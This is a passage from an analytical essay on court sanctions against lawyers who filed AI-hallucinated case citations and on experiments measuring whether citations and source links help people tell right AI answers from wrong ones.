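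The court fined the lawyer $2,500 in November and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used it to help draft and condense arguments, and left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Condensing a draft relies mostly on the supplied text, so he may have thought the tool was only rewriting what he had given it. That would make the case relevant to whether trust in answers from supplied sources carries over to answers from memory, but it is a guess about his state of mind.

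Leiske is weak evidence that misdescribed cases are replacing invented ones, because the original brief also contained invented citations. Misdescribed cases are not new either. Castel noted that, with one full and one partial exception, the real decisions in the Mata brief did not support the points the lawyers cited them for. Perhaps misdescribed cases were always common and have become more noticeable as the invented ones disappear.

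Charlotin's data could help to settle this, because he records separately whether a filing contained fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases. A quarterly rise in the share of rulings that involve only misrepresented cases would support the idea of a shift. The test would still miss a good deal, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI, and a judge who finds a real case cited for the wrong point may attribute it to ordinary bad advocacy.

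### How lawyers explain themselves

Some lawyers say they did not understand the tool. The clearest example is Schwartz, who testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. Ignorance was more believable in early 2023 than it is now, and it does not easily explain why a lawyer who chairs an AI subcommittee would file fabricated citations.

Others say they were ill or short of time. In a 2025 case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, a lawyer said he had been in hospital from 2 to 8 May. The court pointed out that he filed the brief on 27 May, more than two weeks after he left. In Delaware, a lawyer acting as local counsel said he had received a filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The court fined only the other two lawyers involved (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Lawyers in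 a hurry can over-rely on AI output without trusting it too much.

A lawyer's explanation that AI had given good results before would be the most relevant to spillover, but it is the hardest to find. The Leiske lawyer had experience with his tool, and it may well have worked for him before, but Brinsa does not report that he gave this as his reason. In another case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to send its ruling to the judges in two other cases in which she had used AI. She may have had good results from earlier use, but that use does not show that success made her less careful.

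In some cases, trust in AI played no part in the mistake of the person who signed the filing. In Garner v. Kadince, an unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT, and the lawyers said they did not know. They filed a colleague's work without reviewing it, much as LoDuca did.

All these explanations come from people trying to avoid punishment, who have legal reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A lawyer who says "I did not know it could invent cases" is denying bad faith, while one who says "it had always been right, so I stopped checking" is admitting to a breach of the duty to check. Even if spillover were common, then, lawyers would have a good reason not to mention it. Statements about checking can also be false. The law firm Morris James (2025) describes a man without a lawyer who insisted that he had confirmed every citation in his motion, although some of the cases did not exist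 and others did not support his points.

### Why the count gives no rate of over-trust

The database contains people whose false citations reached a court and drew a ruling. It leaves out everyone who checked an assistant's citations and removed the bad ones, everyone whose citations happened to be right, and everyone whose errors went unnoticed. A simple identity shows what is missing:

rulings = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation in the draft × share of those that nobody corrects × share of those that lead to a recorded ruling

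Only the number of rulings is known. Suppose that 5% of AI-assisted filings have a false citation in the draft, and that one in ten of those that reach a court with the citation uncorrected leads to a ruling in the database. If there were 100,000 AI-assisted filings in the third quarter, the 376 rulings would mean that people failed to correct 75% of the bad drafts. If there were a million, the figure would be 7.5%. The database is equally consistent with both, so we can't tell from it whether most people check their citations properly.

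The same problem affects the trend in rulings, which fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third. If better models had halved the share of drafts with a false citation, and the number of filings and the chance of a ruling had stayed the same, then the share of those drafts that nobody corrected must have risen by 63%. In that case, Charlotin could be right that better technology is reducing the number of cases, even as users become less careful, since fewer errors would also give them fewer reminders to check.

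Even a reliable figure for uncorrected drafts would measure reliance without showing how much of it came from over-trust, haste or poor supervision. Separating these causes would require knowing what each person had used the assistant for before and how well it had done. Courts can ask about this. But when Will ordered the Leiske lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief and how his team had checked the citations, she did not ask what he had used the tool for before or how often he had found it wrong.

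## Cases in which lawyers mistook what the tool was working from

Schwartz mistook a chatbot with no sources for a search engine. Other lawyers had better reason to think that the answers came from sources, because they used legal research products, read an answer on a search page, or asked an assistant only to tidy up their own draft. Their cases are therefore more relevant to whether trust in answers drawn from sources carries over to answers from memory.

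A lawyer may leave a citation unchecked because their trust in answers drawn from sources has carried over to answers given from memory, or because they wrongly believe the tool is consulting a source. If a label had marked the answer as coming from memory, a lawyer with only the false belief would have checked it, while one whose trust had carried over might still have accepted it. Lawyers rarely tell a court which reason applied to them, but their accounts contain some clues.

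### An outline made with three tools

Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it had denied or delayed coverage in bad faith. In April 2025, the two sides disagreed about whether State Farm could keep some of its internal notes confidential. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes, asked each side for a short brief.

Trent Copeland, the most senior lawyer on Lacey's team, was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the deadline. He sent his colleagues an outline with case citations instead of a draft. He later said in a sworn declaration that he believed he had first used Westlaw's AI research tool and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers that he had recently come across in training at his firm. He had also briefly used Gemini, Google's general assistant, to look for cases about insurers accused of bad faith.

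Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, built the brief around this outline. ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* reports that they did not know Copeland had used AI and did not ask. Keian Vahedy, who wrote the draft, did his own research on Westlaw and checked the cases he found there, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Copeland's firm and assumed someone there had already checked those.

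Wilner found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers' list of corrections has ten entries. Two are cases that do not seem to exist, two are real cases with only the page number wrong, and six are real cases with quotations that the lawyers had to remove or replace. Looking up each case by name would have exposed only the two nonexistent ones.

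A knowledgeable reader also could not have counted on the false quotations sounding wrong. The lawyers pointed out that the quotations stated generally accepted rules, and Wilner agreed that they were not far off. He wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked up the cases.

When Wilner asked about two of the citations, the lawyers replaced them and filed a new version the same day that still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, said he had been confident that the problem was mostly limited to those two citations and came from trouble formatting and uploading the brief. But Wilner had found the two after reading only a small sample of the cited cases, which was a strong reason to doubt the rest.

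Wilner refused to consider the briefs, denied Lacey the documents she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his own fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalise any lawyer individually.

The record does not show which tool produced the errors. Copeland said he could not tell whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had copied his notes wrongly, and Wilner made no finding on this. Lacey is therefore poor evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw invents cases. A plausible guess is that Gemini supplied both nonexistent cases, because a tool that takes its cases from a legal database has less opportunity to cite one that does not exist.

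Part of the difficulty is that an outline doesn't show where each citation came from. In Westlaw, a lawyer can open a case from the answer that cites it. Once the lawyer pastes the citation into an outline, it looks the same as one that a model supplied from memory. Vahedy's own cases, which he had checked, then went into the same brief, and no reader could have told the three kinds of citation apart.

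Copeland's mistake looks more like a false belief about his notes than a spillover of trust. He said he thought the notes reflected current law and accurately copied the sources he had reviewed. He did not describe becoming careless after a long run of good results. CoCounsel was new to him, and he already knew the State Bar of California's guidance on the risks of AI. His trust in the two legal products may have carried over to Gemini during the same research, but he did not say so. The K&L Gates lawyers do describe trust that carried over, from years of good work by Copeland and his firm to this one outline, but they were trusting a person, as LoDuca was in Mata.

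### A platform that the lawyer thought was using Westlaw

State Farm was the injured party in Lacey, but a year later its own lawyers made a similar mistake. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga was suing over delays in repairing her fire-damaged home in Carson, California. Her lawyers found false citations in State Farm's filings, and the company's lawyers admitted that AI had generated them, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026).

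Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's lawyers, used Irys, an AI platform for legal work. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Robinson reviewed the filings and found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight documents, as well as real cases with the wrong names and quotations that did not appear in the decisions. Robinson said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations.

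Brinsa compared this belief with the product's current documentation, which describes a search of CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. The documentation also describes a separate function, Cite Check, meant to confirm that a case exists, is cited accurately and is still good law. Irys advertises that users need no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa acknowledges that none of this shows which features Robinson had or what she saw on her screen.

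It is also unclear how Irys produced the seven cases. If Robinson asked for a draft and no search ran, the model must have supplied them from memory. If a search ran, the model may have added cases the search had not returned. Either way, a citation check on the finished text should have caught nonexistent cases, so the check probably never ran or did not work.

Her firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. A Los Angeles judge imposed a $999.99 penalty. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that a $1,000 penalty would have required a notice to the State Bar.

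If Robinson's account is accurate, this is the clearest example of a false belief about a tool. She was wrong about where the cases came from and about whether anything had checked them. The second error probably mattered more, because a lawyer may still open a case she thinks came from a database, but has a reason not to if she thinks software has already checked the citation.

Spillover between products may also have contributed. Brinsa suggests that some of the trust lawyers have in Westlaw, a database with a long record, can carry over to an AI platform with a short record when it is used alongside Westlaw and handles the same documents. This would help explain why Robinson assumed a connection that the makers of Irys do not advertise. But this is Brinsa's interpretation, and Robinson is not reported to have said it.

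Her account deserves the same caution as other lawyers' explanations. According to the AI Incident Database, she failed to verify "some citations". If she verified others, she may not have been relying fully on an automatic check.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Robinson would have been taking a risk even if Irys had worked as she believed. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions to three legal research products that retrieve documents before they answer, and to GPT-4 without retrieval (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%.

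Some questions were deliberately difficult, and a few rested on a false premise, so the rates in everyday work may have been lower. The companies have also changed their products since. The study is still useful because it separates the promise of a real citation from the promise of an accurate answer, which a lawyer might confuse. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link can lead to a real case, as promised, while the answer misstates what the court decided.

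In the worked example near the start, skipping a check was better only when accuracy was above 90%. None of the products was that accurate on these questions, so even a lawyer who correctly believed that an answer came from Westlaw's AI tool would have been wrong to file it unread.

Retrieval can increase the number of errors that get through if it makes people check less. Suppose a lawyer using GPT-4 leaves one answer in five unchecked, and that every check catches an error. At GPT-4's 43% rate, about nine wrong answers per 100 would get through. At Lexis+ AI's 17% rate, more would get through if the lawyer left more than about half of the answers unchecked. Magesh and colleagues did not measure how often lawyers check, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

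Later tests are more favourable. In October 2025, Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, published a comparison of three legal research products, ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without AI. The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores combine accuracy with the quality of the cited authorities and how usable the answer was, so they are not accuracy rates. The comparison also left out the research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The results suggest that a lawyer may reasonably prefer the tested products to unaided research, but they do not suggest that the lawyer can stop reading the cases.

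In Fan and colleagues' tests of general models, web search helped much less with law than with research papers or medicine. A lawyer who sees that an assistant has searched the web has therefore learned little about whether its legal claims are right.

### An AI answer on a search page

The lawyers in Lacey and the Irys case chose to use AI, but an English prosecutor may not have. In April 2026, Ravinder Dhillon of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called R v J. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that both sides later agreed the case did not exist.

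In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the boy's lawyers challenged the decision. Dhillon told the High Court that the citation was an error and that she had meant R v JTB, a real decision from 2009. The lawyers replied that her legal propositions were not in that case either. In October, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, which depended on whether the principles in her record were legally wrong. They had already rejected the criticisms of those principles, so they dismissed the challenge.

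According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the judgment does not mention AI, but the Guardian reported that it understood an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". It added that its policy bars staff from using AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy.

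If the Guardian is right, a policy on using AI may not have helped much. Lawyers used search engines to find cases long before chatbots, and the AI answer appears without a separate request. A prosecutor could read it without deciding to use AI, and so without thinking of the policy.

Search pages also give people a reason to extend their trust. A page in a list of search results normally exists, even if its contents are wrong, so someone who has used such lists for 20 years may expect a case named in the summary above them to exist too. That would be spillover from the links to the generated text. The same person might also falsely believe that the summary only reports what the linked pages contain. Dhillon's public explanation is not enough to tell whether she thought either of these things, so the incident shows only that both are possible.

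The answer may not have come purely from memory, either. Search summaries usually draw on pages the search has found, and the model may have garbled a page about a real case. The names R v J and R v JTB are similar enough to make this plausible. But Dhillon may equally have looked for a real case to fit the citation after the error was discovered.

The false citation lasted much longer than those in the American filings. A chief crown prosecutor confirmed Dhillon's decision six days after he made it, with the invented case still in the record. The boy's lawyers could not look up the case until the CPS disclosed the record in October, more than five months later. By contrast, Wilner found two errors in the Lacey brief within hours.

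### Formatting and editing

The cases closest to the question are those in which a lawyer gave an assistant some text without asking it to add anything. In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers accused Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. In April 2025, an Anthropic data scientist filed a declaration as an expert witness, and the publishers' lawyers could not find one of the articles it cited.

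One of Anthropic's outside lawyers explained that she had given Claude the correct link to a real article and asked it for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. Her firm's manual check missed the mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) likewise traces an incorrect citation in an expert's declaration to a lawyer's attempt to format it with AI. The judge struck out the passage that relied on the article.

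The lawyer seems to have believed that Claude would read the article at the link, which would have made this a grounded task. But unless software opens the page and adds it to the context, the model has to guess the title and authors from the address and from what it learned in training. The pattern of errors suggests that Claude guessed, though a model can also misreport a page it has opened. Nothing in the lawyer's explanation suggests that she would have trusted Claude to recall the authors from memory.

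In Noland v. Land of the Free, the lawyer told the California Court of Appeal that he had written his briefs himself, given ChatGPT the full drafts to improve the writing, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. In September 2025 the court fined him $10,000 and ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025) adds that the court held the appeal frivolous because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

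A lawyer in Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe started more carefully. In a declaration quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025), the lawyer described researching a brief on Westlaw and adding some of the authorities found there. The lawyer then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar and spelling and improve badly phrased sentences. The brief ended up with hallucinated citations.

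A language model can introduce citation errors when it edits a draft. Unlike a spelling checker, which changes only individual words, it usually writes the whole text again and may not copy every citation exactly. If asked to make an argument stronger, it may also add support that was not in the draft.

Even very accurate copying can introduce errors into a long document. Suppose a model copies each citation correctly 99.5% of the time and that its errors are independent. A brief with 27 citations, like the one in Lacey, then has an 87% chance (0.995^27) of getting through one edit with every citation intact. After three rounds of editing, the chance is 67% (0.995^81). A lawyer who checked a few citations after each round would probably find no errors.

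The lawyers in both editing cases seem to have believed, wrongly, that using the tool to edit a brief could not change the law in it. The lawyer in Noland said he had not known that ChatGPT would add citations or make things up, and the lawyer in Green Building described the work as correcting the language. Their belief is easier to excuse than Schwartz's, because an edit does rest on a supplied text, and most of what comes back is the lawyer's own work.

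It is harder to tell whether trust also spilled over. A lawyer who had edited 50 briefs with an assistant, found every citation intact, and so checked the next brief less carefully would be showing complacency. It would be spillover if the lawyer had used the assistant mostly for letters and emails and then trusted it with a brief. Neither lawyer is known to have described any earlier use, so either explanation is possible.

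The lawyer in Noland also relied on other AI tools to check ChatGPT's work. Such tools can catch an invented quotation if they look up the case and compare the words, but if they only read the brief for errors, they have no more access to the decision than ChatGPT had and will miss a well-written false quotation. He may have thought that using several tools amounted to a check against the sources. If so, this was a second false belief, and it made reading the brief himself seem less necessary.

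In Green Building, the lawyer did the Westlaw research before Copilot edited the text, so the research did not cover Copilot's changes. The same problem arose in Leiske, where the lawyer used AI to condense his arguments. Law firms already have software that marks every difference between two drafts. Running it after an AI edit would have revealed each new or altered citation, whatever the lawyer believed about the AI. It would not have helped Copeland or Robinson, who had no earlier draft with correct citations to compare.

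## Experiments on citations and source links

Most of the lawyers in these cases had citations they could have looked up. A citation lets a reader check an answer, but a reader who doesn't check may still take it as a sign that the answer has support. Researchers have tested whether visible sources help people tell supported answers from unsupported ones or make them trust both more. The results seem to conflict, mainly because some studies measured general trust and others compared how people treated right and wrong answers.

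### Trust and discrimination

Discrimination here means how well a person separates good answers from bad ones. A simple measure is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts or rejects every answer scores zero.

Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without citations, and 80% and 50% with them. Citations make people trust the answers more, but the gap is still 30 points, so people are no better at telling which answers are wrong. Psychologists often prefer a measure called d′, which converts each percentage into a distance on a bell curve. Here d′ rises only from 0.78 to 0.84, so the conclusion hardly depends on the measure.

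Whether such a cue does harm depends on how often the answers are right. In the worked example near the start, a check took 10 units and an undetected error lost 100. Accepting a right answer unchecked saves 10 units, and accepting a wrong one loses 90 more than checking it would. If the cue makes the user accept 10 more answers per hundred unchecked and the answers are summaries that are 95% accurate, 9.5 of those 10 are right and 0.5 are wrong, so the user gains 50 units overall. If they are answers from memory that are 60% accurate, 6 are right and 4 are wrong, so the user loses 300. The same citations would help the user with grounded tasks and hurt them with ungrounded ones.

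### Citations attached to finished answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Software searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results as citations. For some participants, it attached links from other people's questions instead. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address.

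GPT-4 wrote each answer before the search ran, so it used none of the links, even the relevant ones. The citations made answers that apparently came from memory look as if they were based on sources. An assistant creates a similar impression when it adds a reference it has recalled or invented.

Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, they found that citations added 0.39 points and irrelevant links took away 0.27. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the net gain from random citations was only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

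The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If stable differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, the true standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large as the published ones. The effect of having citations would then be barely significant, and the difference between relevant and irrelevant links would no longer be significant.

That second difference is puzzling because participants hovered over the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. In the rest, they saw the same bare citation numbers whether the links were relevant or not. Answers with irrelevant links that participants did check averaged 7.55. If checking irrelevant links lowered the rating of one answer in ten by about 0.6 points, the group average would fall by only 0.06, far less than 0.27. Some of the difference may come from which people happened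 to be in each group.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This may be because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, the explanation Ding and colleagues favour, so the result does not establish that checking lowers trust. The researchers counted hovering over a citation as checking it, and did not measure whether anyone opened and read a cited page.

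*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, provides better evidence that wrong links can raise trust. In a preregistered experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average. Reference links raised their trust in AI answers, even when the links were wrong or invented. Showing how certain the model was lowered trust, whether its certainty was high or low. However, colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors in an experiment reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues.

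Both citation experiments measured stated trust. Ding and colleagues also did not grade the answers for accuracy, so their ratings cannot show whether citations made people better or worse at spotting false ones.

### Separate results for right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) looked at right and wrong answers separately. The study gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three source links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves, and nobody told them which answers were right.

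The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta when their final answer matched Theta's. The table shows the percentages, along with the gap and average calculated from them.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 | 72.7 |
| Explanation only | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 | 80.5 |
| Sources only | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 | 70.8 |
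| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 | 78.4 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

Sources alone helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap in agreement between the two grew by 16 points, while average agreement barely changed. Explanations alone mainly made people agree more often, whether Theta was right or wrong.

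The improvement started from a low level. With neither sources nor an explanation, participants' final answers were right about 45% of the time. With sources alone, they were right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and participants still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search tool Perplexity and found that they were all real and relevant and mostly gave accurate information. A reader given an invented reference has no such page to compare with the answer. The result therefore applies to wrong answers shown with real sources, and cannot show how people would treat fabricated citations.

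Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. Readers can notice a contradiction without a source, but a model can also make up a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

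### Why the findings seem to conflict

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also rated answers and their own confidence, with results much like those of Ding and colleagues. On a seven-point scale, sources raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.55 to 5.50 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. In both cases, sources also made participants think Theta had justified its answer better. From these ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that sources simply raise trust.

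The same links can therefore make people, on average, more confident in wrong answers and somewhat less likely to accept them. People who read a source and see that it contradicts the assistant can reject the answer, while those who don't read it or misunderstand it may become more confident.

People can also get better at telling accurate answers from false ones while their general trust falls. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 560 people and found that, compared with participants who had no web search results, those who had them rated hallucinated answers as less accurate but did not rate genuine answers lower. Participants with search results also had a lower opinion of the model overall. These findings concern beliefs about accuracy, not reliance, but they show that a company that judged a source display by how much people trusted the product might reject one that helped them find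 errors.

An answer can be true even though its citation is irrelevant, and a user who rejects it because of the bad citation has rejected a correct answer. Ding and colleagues varied whether the links supported the answer, while Kim and colleagues varied whether the answer was true.

### How often people look at the sources

Sources can improve discrimination only if people use them, and most people do not. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them.

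When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they had not. Without sources, the figure was about 20%. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the pages were relevant. Opening a page is evidently a poor measure of whether someone has found and understood the part that matters.

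*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several AI assistants, found similarly low rates. Participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate, which suggests participants mostly judged answers by how plausible they sounded.

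People may check sources more often when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study in which 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud during a video call. Participants checked sources in about 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave them. The researchers had also suggested that participants ask for sources, which may explain the higher rate as much as being watched does.

More links may increase checking without increasing trust. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of people with five citations checked at least one over the ten questions, compared with 25% of those with one, though five citation numbers also give a participant more chances to hover over one by accident. A user with one link to check may do just as well as a user with five, especially if the first of the five supports the answer and the fourth is invented.

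### Full texts, passages and explanations as checking aids

If few people open a source, an interface could show them the evidence directly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this on a grounded task. A model extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced 30% of the model's answers with plausible wrong ones, and 162 people judged whether each answer was correct.

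One group had the full article, and a second had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search method. A third had a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The researchers excluded responses on articles where people seemed not to have used their aid, so the experiment measures how well the aids work when people use them, not how often people would use them.

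Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted an answer and how often its judgements were correct. From these two figures, we can work out how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let *r* be the share of right answers accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones:

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *r* and gives *w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. The table's two middle columns come from this calculation and are approximate because the 30% is an average.

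| Checking aid | Overall acceptance (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5 | 91 | 26 | 85.7 | 45.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 64.7 | 84 | 19 | 83.1 | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 86.5 | 98 | 60 | 80.8 | 25.4 |

People with the full article and people with passages were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups accepted right answers about 65 points more often than wrong ones. People with passages were faster and rejected more answers of both kinds. They may have rejected some right answers because the evidence they needed was in a paragraph they did not have. With a model's explanation, the gap fell below 40 points, and people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

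The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor test of a checking aid. Most of the answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still did fairly well, and an aid that encourages acceptance will look better as the assistant becomes more reliable. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the group with explanations would have had the best overall accuracy, at 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for passages. It would also have let through three errors in every hundred answers, more than twice as many as the group with the full article.

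The comparison was somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. Although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, a model told to look for errors might have helped more. Still, users outside the laboratory can easily mistake a justification for a check, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

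The explanations also affected trust in the extracted answers. Participants given explanations rated their trust in the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article, although participants trusted all three aids about equally. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more answers because of the explanations and then inferred that the model extracting the answers was accurate. If so, their trust would rest partly on errors they had missed.

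The choice of aid mattered most for answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats or a main finding. For simple facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. A legal proposition is usually closer to an answer that combines several facts, since a lawyer has to know the facts of a case and the court's reasoning to judge whether the case supports an argument. A lawyer shown three matching paragraphs could confirm that the court used certain words and still miss the paragraph that limits their meaning.

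### Citations combined with stated uncertainty

An assistant could also prompt people to check sources by expressing doubt beside its citations. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a 2025 pilot of this idea with six people. Half of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure", and half cited an unrelated page. Participants checked the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that did not. When they checked, they adopted 58% of the answers with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

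Those figures suggest that people who look at a citation can recognise a bad one, but the pilot's numbers are hard to reconcile. Overall, participants adopted 55% of answers with unrelated citations. Since they adopted so few of those they checked, they must have adopted about 99% of those they left unchecked, compared with only about 62%, by the same arithmetic, of unchecked answers with matching citations. Yet participants who had not looked at the source had no obvious way to tell the two kinds apart. With six participants, even the direction of the effects needs confirmation.

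Sohn and colleagues also made half of the answers wrong, independently of whether the citation matched. A participant who rejected every answer with an unrelated citation would have rejected many correct ones. Rejecting those answers is reasonable when the user needs a source they can rely on, but the adoption rates therefore measure how people respond to missing support, not how well they detect false answers.

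### A trusted format and an invented citation

Someone may have learned from experience that answers with citations are usually right. Suppose nine in ten of the cited answers they see are based on a search and are 95% accurate, while the rest come from memory and are 60% accurate. Cited answers are then right 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). Under the assumptions used earlier, skipping a check is better whenever accuracy is above 90%, so a person who can't tell the two kinds of answer apart does better to accept all cited answers than to check them all.

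That rule fails on answers given from memory, even though the person has not overestimated how accurate cited answers are in general. If they could better tell searched answers from those given from memory, they could check only the latter.

Opening the link would often reveal an invented citation, but participants in these experiments checked too few citations to catch most fakes. A user who opens the links for 26% of answers, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, would miss 74% of answers with an invented citation, even if they recognised every fake they opened. At the 10% rate at which Ding and colleagues' participants hovered, the user would miss 90%. Several fakes in one document would give an occasional checker more chances to find one, but most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link and would still find none.

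None of these researchers first taught people that cited answers were reliable and then showed them invented citations. To do so, they could give one group a series of cited answers that participants confirm as correct, and give another group the same answers without citations. Both groups would then see cited answers that the assistant gave from memory, some with invented sources. If the first group accepted more of the answers with invented sources without checking them, people would have learned to trust the format, and not just the assistant. The researchers would also need to compare how many correct answers each group accepted, because the training might have made people more likely to accept any answer.

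Ding and colleagues expected people to check fewer citations as they went through the ten questions, but found no clear change. Ten questions may be too few for a habit to form, and participants received no confirmation that the answers were right. The researchers also expected people who had checked an irrelevant citation to trust later answers less, but a supplementary analysis comparing the three answers before and after a check found that they did not.

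By contrast, the Edinburgh student who found that ChatGPT's references did not exist became warier. A failed search for a source one needs is much harder to dismiss than a strange web address that appears briefly when the mouse is over a link. Users may take an unrelated link for a fault in the search software, and then they have no reason to doubt the answer itself.

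## Interface labels that show when an answer has no source

Participants in the citation experiments had something to check, but an answer given from memory may appear without a source, and the user has to notice that it is missing. Designers could label such answers instead. Pilots have worked for decades with similar labels that show an autopilot's mode, because the autopilot can treat the same setting differently in different modes. Their experience suggests which labels people miss.

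### Mode confusion in the cockpit

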